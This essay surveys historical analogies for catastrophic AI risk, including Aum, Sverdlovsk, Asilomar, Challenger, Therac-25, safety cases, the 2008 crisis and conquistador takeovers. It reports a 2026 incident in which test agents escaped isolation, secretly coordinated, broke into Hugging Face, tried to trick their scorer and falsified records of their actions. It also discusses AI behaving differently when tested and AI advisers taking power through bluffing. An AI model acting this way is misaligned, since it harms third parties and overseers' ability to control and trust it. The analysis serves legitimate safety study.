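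*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of such people. AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude, and the risk would rise with it. Aum's experience complicates this calculation because it suggests that formal training is a poor measure of who could succeed. AI that gives people only written instructions may remove one obstacle among many, but AI that can guide someone through each practical difficulty as it arises could supply much of what the cult lacked. In that case, Aum's failure in the 1990s would be weak evidence about future attempts.

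Successful attacks have also been very rare. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. David Manheim, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. One possible answer is that few people have the skill, and another is that few people want to kill at random. AI would change the supply of skill much more directly than the number of people who want to kill. The low count is only weakly reassuring, however, because a single engineered pandemic could kill more people than all past attacks combined.

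AI writers seldom discuss how the police handled Aum's early attacks. When the cult sprayed material from one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be early signs of more effective ones, and that a firm response to early offences could prevent worse ones. For AI, that would mean investigating clumsy attempts at misuse as well as restricting what models will tell people.

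The deadliest known accident of this kind happened inside a government programme. In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues traced the outbreak to a military microbiology facility. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the facility, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. According to UTMB, a medical university in Texas, a maintenance worker had removed an air filter and nobody replaced it before production resumed.

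Secrecy made the accident worse. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors could have saved more lives if they had known. American intelligence agencies worked out what had happened only after press reports led them to re-examine satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. The accident further damaged relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 but, unlike the nuclear treaties, had no inspectorate.

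Aum and Sverdlovsk therefore suggest different remedies. Someone thinking of Aum will worry about lone attackers and dangerous knowledge, and will want to limit who can use the most capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such limits, along with better biosecurity and legal liability for developers. They discuss Sverdlovsk in a separate chapter on accidents, where they recommend audits and a better safety culture. Limits on public access would not have fixed the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that non-state actors may now be a more significant risk than governments. However, at least 15 countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, with far more money and expertise than Aum had.

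### What the biologists agreed at Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and contacted Berg to demand that the work stop. Mertz gave up the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the later debate over recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, to this episode.

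In 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would have created self-copying DNA carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to self-copying DNA. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause.

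Participants at the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and loosening as knowledge improved. It defined four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants put even more trust in biological barriers, meaning bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to defer a few types of experiment, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

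AI developers have borrowed from this system. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy set out "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that Asilomar helped to shape, with stricter precautions for more capable systems. But AI has no good equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because a stolen model will run on any suitable computer. Developers therefore have to rely almost entirely on security measures around the model.

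Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports three rival accounts of the Asilomar conference from the historian Luis Campos. It was a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of useful science, or a way for an elite to serve its own interests by heading off regulation. Katja Grace's 2015 study for MIRI, which examined whether Asilomar held lessons for AI, gives some support to all three. Grace found that the conference apparently improved general laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation, but that the dangers that prompted it turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time.

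That result makes Asilomar hard to use as evidence that self-government works. If the experiments were harmless, no disaster would have followed under any set of rules. The conference does show that competing scientists can agree to stop for a while, but not that their rules would have contained a real danger, which is what AI developers would need to know.

Asilomar's agenda was also narrow. The scientists agreed on precautions against accidents, but the organisers left out deliberate misuse, which the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation took part in it. The Soviet government would soon break the convention on a large scale.

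Participants also gave little attention to money. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Cobb thinks that if participants had known about the filing, the exercise would have looked like a way to get rich quick. The rules soon came under commercial pressure, and a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. AI companies would start with far larger financial interests than the biologists had in 1975.

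Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, argue that the popular account of Asilomar stops too soon. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research in June 1976, on the same evening that the US government announced guidelines based on Asilomar. A review board of citizens then met in public twice a week through the autumn, while the research faced the threat of a complete local ban. The board demanded more than the federal guidelines, including regular laboratory inspections. The city adopted the board's rules in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough, for AI or anything else. Cambridge at least shows that outside oversight need not drive an industry away, but a city council can inspect a local laboratory much more easily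 than it can inspect a model that people use all over the world.

### The anniversary in 2025

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, used the same conference centre to draw up principles for AI. Biologists returned in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, and AI was one of their five themes. About 300 people came from six continents, and the organisers deliberately included young researchers, social scientists and critics of biotechnology.

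The larger group could not agree on a single conclusion. Participants instead produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from about a tenth of those present. Cobb thinks the meeting was bound to fall short of its ambitions but doesn't consider this a failure, because the 1975 conference had one limited aim that a vote could settle. A participant quoted by Cernea Clark called the meeting the first leg of a relay race and acknowledged that others were frustrated. The meeting again left gaps, with no real debate about editing human embryos or about "gain of function" research, in which virologists study how natural viruses might become more dangerous.

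Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, finds it hard to imagine a repeat of the 1975 Asilomar conference. He says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that very few people were doing genetic engineering at the time, so experts could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide. Lawyers at the conference had also warned the scientists that others would regulate them if they did not act, which suggests that the threat of outside control helped produce the agreement.

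Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) interprets both meetings as performances in which scientists took responsibility by declaring it publicly. Such performances can have practical value, because outsiders can hold people to a public promise. This interpretation also explains why holding an AI meeting at the same place has symbolic value even if it produces no enforceable rules.

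Cobb's lesson is that people have to debate a technology before large commercial interests form around it, and he thinks that moment has passed for AI. The biologists who recently called for a moratorium on "mirror life", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, are acting at that earlier stage, which AI developers passed years ago.

### Whether AI resembles a pathogen

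The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has compared AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), Manheim argues that such comparisons mislead more than they help. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could also do harm through computer networks, political systems and economies that nobody designed to withstand it. Medicine has established ways to respond to epidemics, and laboratories have standards that researchers mostly accept because their own safety depends on them. Manheim found nothing comparable for AI, not even an organisation to receive accident reports. A 2025 California law has narrowed that last gap by requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

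Readers disputed some of the biology. One noted that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another that immunologists would hardly call their field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least know how to find an answer, through laboratory tests and then trials, even when it is expensive. Nobody has an equally reliable way to establish that an AI system is safe before its release. This difference matters most for policy, because a regulator who copies drug approval or biosafety rules assumes that comparable tests exist for AI.

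One commenter objected on more basic grounds that nobody can judge an analogy good or bad overall by adding up similarities and differences, since two people may be almost identical to a cardiologist but share no taste in films. The same commenter argued that every introduction to AI risk has to rely on imperfect comparisons, because even calling AI a "system" invites comparison with other systems that will mislead in some respects. Another reader had found that a single sentence comparing AI to something familiar could convey perhaps 30 percent of the case to a complete beginner.

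Manheim accepted that people need analogies. He wrote that it is fine to say that AI is progressing exponentially and that COVID-19 showed the need to act early on exponential growth, but he objected to the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. By then the two sides disagreed about little except the title. Readers can check a comparison if it states which feature it depends on. Otherwise, it will probably carry over features that nobody has examined. Vermeer makes the comparison suitably conditional, proposing that governance like that of genetic engineering might suit AI that is both widely accessible and very dangerous, while other kinds of AI would need other models.

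Even careful comparisons with biology draw more attention to some dangers than others, because they make rapid spread, small groups of attackers and early action easy to imagine. Second Thoughts observes that public discussion may exaggerate these further because much of the writing comes from advocacy groups with reasons to stress the worst case, while most of the people who know the risks best work in laboratories and government. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* adds that concentrating on AI may distract policy-makers from gaps in biosecurity that exist regardless of AI.

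Disease is a poor guide to harm from a product that people value. Suppressing a virus doesn't deprive people of anything they wanted from it, whereas restricting AI means giving up medical research, profits and perhaps military strength. Pathogens also don't plan, so disease offers no example of a danger that notices its overseers and tries to mislead them.

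## Industrial accidents and financial crises

Power stations, radiotherapy machines and banks exist to be useful, and the people who run them usually want them to be safe. When one of them fails disastrously, investigators often find warnings that managers explained away and small faults that did little harm until they combined, rather than an enemy or a single broken part. Researchers who base a threat model on such cases attribute the danger to organisations and connected systems, and look for remedies in design, incident reporting and outside inspection.

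### Three Mile Island, Challenger and Therac-25

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

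Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts another. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. He was pessimistic about remedies because every added safety device is another part that can interact with the rest. He thought society should give up nuclear power.

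The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept a danger over several years. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After some early flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttle had returned safely. The engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made further damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because the weather would be colder than on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded in 1996 that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, so firing a few rule-breakers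 would not have fixed the problem.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the Challenger disaster to show the limits of encouraging people to speak up. The engineers repeatedly objected but had no power over the decision to launch.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the machine could fire its high-power beam without the parts that should have been in the beam's path. An earlier model had the same software fault, but it also had mechanical and electrical safeguards, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer had removed those safeguards from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. When hospitals reported injuries, the company at first told them that an overdose was impossible.

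Nancy Leveson, an engineer who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, later developed an approach called systems safety. It treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system, including its managers and regulators, because an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. An analyst starts with the losses to avoid, works out which system states could lead to them, and asks what should prevent each one and how anyone would know if that control had stopped working. The best remedy is a redesign that makes the dangerous state impossible.

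Kroll and colleagues use this approach to answer Perrow. They accept that extra controls can make a system more dangerous if engineers simply add them to an existing design, but argue that controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. A redesign that removes a hazard can also reduce both risk and complexity. For AI, someone persuaded by Perrow would doubt that another monitoring program makes an agent safer, and someone persuaded by Leveson would also ask whether the agent needs internet access at all.

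### Commercial pressure at Boeing

Writers on AI often cite Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of competition between companies, which was not the main issue in the previous three cases. Two of these airliners crashed within months of each other. Boeing had been racing to match a fuel-efficient model from Airbus. The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically.

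According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the software's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one, so a single faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences. Regulators later grounded the fleet for well over a year.

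The tanker argument has a close parallel in AI, where a developer may show that a model performs well on safety tests and a customer may then connect it to tools and data the tests never covered. Kroll and colleagues describe other habits in AI companies that resemble Boeing's, such as rewarding staff for releases and giving safety reviewers no power to stop them.

The US Navy's submarine safety record suggests that an organisation can resist this kind of pressure. After losing a submarine with everyone on board in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to keep hulls watertight and make sure that a flooding submarine can surface. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that inspectors certify a submarine only on evidence from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify, not on an estimate that failure is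 unlikely. Separate groups handle design, materials and construction, so that each can check the others. The Navy has lost only one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968. Kroll and colleagues report that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service faster, although nobody has firmly established why it sank.

SUBSAFE is an encouraging case, but the Navy both runs the programme and is its customer, so it doesn't lose sales when an inspection takes an extra month.

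### Two uses of the same disasters

Hendrycks and colleagues list organisational failure alongside rogue AI as a risk. They point out that accidents still happen at nuclear plants, although engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. They therefore argue that developers should focus on preventing accidents from becoming catastrophes. They recommend that each company appoint a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board, release models in stages, and assign at least 30 percent of its research scientists to safety.

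More radically, Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that harm comes from the way technology, people, incentives and institutions interact in a particular use. On this view, making a model more reliable or better aligned with its developers' intentions improves only one component and may not make anyone safer. More accurate facial recognition, for example, can make oppressive surveillance more effective. They accuse AI safety researchers of assuming that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented, and therefore ignoring decades of work on accidents. They consider talk of human extinction a distraction from current harms, which often fall on people who are already badly off.

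The two papers also differ on Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues count the accident at the state-run plant among the disasters that happened without competitive pressure. Kroll and colleagues attribute it to constant rush. The Soviet leadership had demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and the industry played down design flaws. On the night of the accident, a safety test started hours late because nearby factories needed power to meet their production quotas, so the test fell to a shift that did not recognise the danger.

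Kroll and colleagues have the stronger argument, because production targets can push people to cut corners as effectively as a rival company can. Their reading also complicates Hendrycks and colleagues' suggestion that governments may eventually need direct control of general-purpose AI to keep private companies from racing each other. A state project could have its own deadlines, as Chernobyl did.

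A third lesson from Chernobyl is that reactors should be safe by design. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, write that engineers built the first reactors mainly to produce power and then added devices to control their inherent weaknesses. The industry learned from Chernobyl that such devices can fail. Developers now train an AI model on text and try to give it acceptable values afterwards. Aydin and colleagues propose building the values in from the start, for example by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single person who learns from kind teachers. The history supports their criticism of late fixes much better than it supports their remedy. Nuclear engineers could design a reactor that slows down as it overheats because they understood the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how training text produces values.

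The two sides agree more about how organisations fail than their dispute suggests. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official critic without independence or influence only gives the appearance of scrutiny, and cite experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had little effect. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an invented story in which a company's chief risk officer objects to training a more powerful model, loses the argument twice and resigns. An agreement not to criticise the company keeps the public from hearing about it.

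Kroll and colleagues suggest that managers commit themselves in advance, as they do at Google and other large technology companies. Managers there decide how much disruption to a service they will tolerate, and once failures have used up that "error budget", engineers can hold back new features. Executives can overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately awkward, and they have to explain it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues concede that this works partly because a reliable service is good for business. If safety would cost a company money even in the long run, they expect that regulators would have to impose the commitment.

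The accusation that AI safety ignores safety science is too broad. Hendrycks and colleagues explain Perrow's theory and devote several pages to organisations that run dangerous systems well. Both they and Kroll's group have read the literature on accidents, but they disagree about the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers of defence cover each other's holes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the model, while Kroll's group regards it as outdated because it assumes that failures are random.

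### Machines that look for a way out

Hendrycks and colleagues write that many dangerous technologies carry risks of misuse, races and accidents, but only AI could produce systems that pursue goals against their makers' interests. This difference is the best reply to the view that safety science already covers the problem. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island misled the operators, but it did not behave differently when they began to suspect a fault, whereas a capable AI system might behave well whenever it expects a test.

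Touzet and colleagues explain why engineers' usual safety methods are hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. Nuclear regulators require operators to show that a plant would survive a fixed list of severe accidents, such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe together with the worst single failure of a safety system. Nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for countless tasks and it may have abilities that its developers haven't discovered. Models can also find ways around the rules meant to constrain them, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems that developers could prove safe.

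Safety science has a partial answer, because engineers have adapted Leveson's methods to computer security, where attackers look for weaknesses. An organisation also still decides what a model can reach and who responds to an alarm, whatever the model is trying to do. But this answer doesn't justify setting aside the whole question of risk from AI, as Kroll and colleagues do. An analyst who follows them may never check whether a model behaves differently when it is unobserved.

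### Safety cases as a borrowed tool

AI developers have taken the safety case directly from these industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, and it later spread to oil rigs, military aircraft and other hazardous systems. The operator has to make the argument, so regulators don't have to write detailed rules for every design. Since 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has started a research programme on them.

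One common type of AI safety case is an "inability" argument. For example, a developer tests a model on hacking tasks and reports that it could not do them, to support the claim that the model poses no new risk of cyberattack. Such arguments stop working as models improve, so researchers have also sketched safety cases for models that might deceive their developers.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three specialists in safety assurance and law at the University of York, objects that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly justify releasing a model that has already been built. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of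 the argument. An AI developer who follows this practice would also have to justify decisions such as the choice of training data, and record which risks remained and who had accepted them.

The York paper also finds smaller departures. Some researchers want to turn safety cases into fixed standards, although the method was meant to be flexible. Others have proposed that a regulator review a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They apparently did not address the fact that the British defence ministry had considered and rejected risk cases. The criticism applies most strongly to people who justify AI safety cases by their record in other industries, because that record doesn't support an AI version that omits what made the original work.

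Safety cases have a mixed record outside AI. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Leveson warns that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and would prefer that they try to show it is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases often replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. They propose that developers first map out how a model could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each outcome is, and then use the results as evidence in a safety case.

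Following established practice more closely would prevent some of these failures, but researchers would still need a way to gather convincing evidence about a model that may be hiding what it can do.

### The crisis of 2008 and the crash of 2010

Financial crises show how precautions that look independent can fail together. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of American mortgages into securities and sold them in slices. The safest slices would lose money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted at once, and rating agencies gave many of these slices top ratings. Suppose a security fails only if five loans all default, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 if the defaults are independent, but 1 in 10 if one cause would make all five loans default together. When house prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted together. Banks had lent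 heavily to each other and insured each other's securities, so after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, few lenders could tell who would fail next.

Kroll and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis as a case in which new financial products gave people both a reason and a means to underrate and hide risk. Risk can also be underrated when AI safeguards depend on one another. If a developer uses copies of one model to do a task, check the work and watch for misbehaviour, a single flaw may cause all three to fail. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

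The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came from automated traders reacting to each other and involved little hidden risk. According to the American regulators' joint report, an investment firm used a program that sold stock futures at a rate tied to trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The futures stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

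Chin's account of gradual loss of control and the "flash war" described by Hendrycks and colleagues both use this crash as a precedent. The five-second pause worked because every trader in those futures depended on one exchange, which could stop them all. But nobody could pause two hostile armies this way, so governments would have to agree on limits beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend loose coupling, which means separating the parts of a system so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the rest.

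People who start from nuclear history tend to propose an inspectorate like the IAEA. The equivalent model from finance is bank supervision. Touzet and colleagues describe how the US Federal Reserve and its European counterparts make banks show that they could survive a severe recession or market fall. These stress tests follow principles from the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards. The Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. An equivalent body for AI would not need a treaty, but it also couldn't stop a government from ignoring its standards. Touzet and colleagues outline one arrangement in which developers would estimate the harm their models might do, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance.

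The history of banking gives reasons to be cautious about this arrangement. Many financial firms measure "value at risk". If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $1 million at the 95 percent level, it should lose no more than $1 million on 19 days out of 20. The figure doesn't measure how much the portfolio could lose on the remaining day, and such days matter most in a debate about catastrophe. The Basel Committee existed long before the 2008 financial crisis, and its rules already let large banks use their own models to help determine how much capital they needed.

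Firms can also change a risk model when they dislike its results. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by its depositors. An AI company that assesses its own models would face a similar temptation, and an auditor would need to see earlier versions of the assessment to notice the change.

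Writers on AI catastrophe probably use financial cases less than nuclear ones, but the evidence is limited. Of the seven texts compared earlier, four use nuclear or Cold War episodes, two use the Flash Crash, and none uses the 2008 crisis as a main case. Papers on risk management, such as Touzet and colleagues', draw on finance and nuclear power about equally. The Flash Crash comes readily to mind for people who work on AI because it is easy to describe and involves computers, but the 2008 crisis did far more damage and offers more lessons about incentives, ratings and hidden dependence.

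### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI developers had a serious accident of their own. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could exploit security flaws. Some of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the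 test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

OpenAI's handling of early signals in the Hugging Face breach fits the pattern that Vaughan documented at NASA before the Challenger accident, though on a much smaller scale, with two ignored signals in a few weeks compared with years of accepted damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, states that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the alarm to agents using the board and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical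 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The incident also weakens the argument that accidents never involve a system with goals of its own. These agents kept pursuing a passing score by means they had recognised as out of bounds. Their goal was narrow, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that most of the agents' deception was aimed at people rather than at the scorer. OpenAI's choices had helped to produce the behaviour. According to Axios, the company found that some models had been rewarded in training after using unintended methods, which can reinforce the habit. The organisational failure and the agents' misbehaviour both contributed to the accident, so an investigation of only one would have missed much of the cause.

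The Hugging Face incident also supports the York criticism of AI safety cases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A safety case that covered only the decision to release a model would not have applied to this prototype.

One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. How much people learn from it depends partly on who is allowed to ask questions. After Challenger, a presidential commission questioned managers in public. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of the agents' activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation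 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, among other questions. METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's proposal concentrates on the agents' motives and how training produced them. An inquiry like Vaughan's would also examine why the staff on call in June thought it was safe to continue.

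## Conquest, coups and human evolution

Accidents and arms races can end in disaster without anyone trying to take over. Other researchers think the main danger is an agent that seeks power and is capable enough to take it. They often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century to explain how such an agent could win from a weak starting position, and human evolution to explain why an AI system would want to. Two works from 2025 use other parts of history to argue that the agent might instead be a small group of people, or that there might be no such agent.

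### Three small armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues against a claim he had heard from other AI risk researchers, that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, an AI system would have to start with the resources of a country like China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A new system in one laboratory, with no money and no army, would be dangerous only if it had almost godlike abilities.

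Kokotajlo offers three counterexamples. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He marched to its island capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. The expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in the summer of 1520, killing many of his men. He attacked again the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, and took the city.

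Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He promised that he came in peace, ambushed the emperor at their first meeting, gave orders through him for months and then murdered him. The Spanish then ruled through puppets, although they did not end resistance until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 to control its trade. He usually had about a thousand men, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

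Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and is busy with its own feuds. He proposes two causes. One is the conquistadors' better technology, though he doesn't think the advantage was overwhelming. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. The other is skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo reports in a follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

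In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. In the matching AI scenario, humans with AI advisers defeat ordinary humans, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Bluffing could help an AI too. Cortés claimed to speak for a powerful king while defying that king's governor, and an AI system might claim that any later system would give the same advice.

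In a report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith estimated a 40 percent chance that such systems, having caused a trillion dollars of damage, would go on to disempower humanity. Kokotajlo thinks this is too low, and that people reach such figures partly because they misunderstand how conquest works.

Three conquests in about 25 years by men from neighbouring kingdoms are unlikely to be pure luck. Kokotajlo also found Afonso by predicting that a third case would exist and then looking for one, which is better evidence than three hand-picked cases. But a search for successful conquerors leaves out the failures. When a listener asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved. In one of the worst failures, Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men,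 and only four got out. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The three conquests still show that a small force can win, but the failures matter for estimating how often that happens.

### How far ahead the Spanish were

The argument works only if the conquerors' advantage was modest. One reader replied by citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks it was enormous. Devereaux puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies, and argues that horses, steel, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations might each have been enough alone. If he is right, the conquests show that a force with a huge technological lead can defeat a much larger one, and Kokotajlo's opponents never denied that.

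Kokotajlo answers that the Spanish were far from invincible. They were nearly wiped out several times, and many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. After reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests, he ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added the small warships that Cortés had built on the lake around Tenochtitlan, which may have been necessary for victory. The Aztecs learned from their defeats but never quite mastered pikes, which he thinks could have done the most to stop the Spanish.

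This evidence suggests that the attackers' advantage was large at first, but that the defenders might have reduced it with more time. A similar advantage for AI would still be worrying, but the outcome would depend on how quickly people could learn from early encounters. Afonso is the best example of a modest lead on land, though his ships were much better than his enemies' and he aimed only to take ports, not to rule the empires behind them.

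### The disease objection

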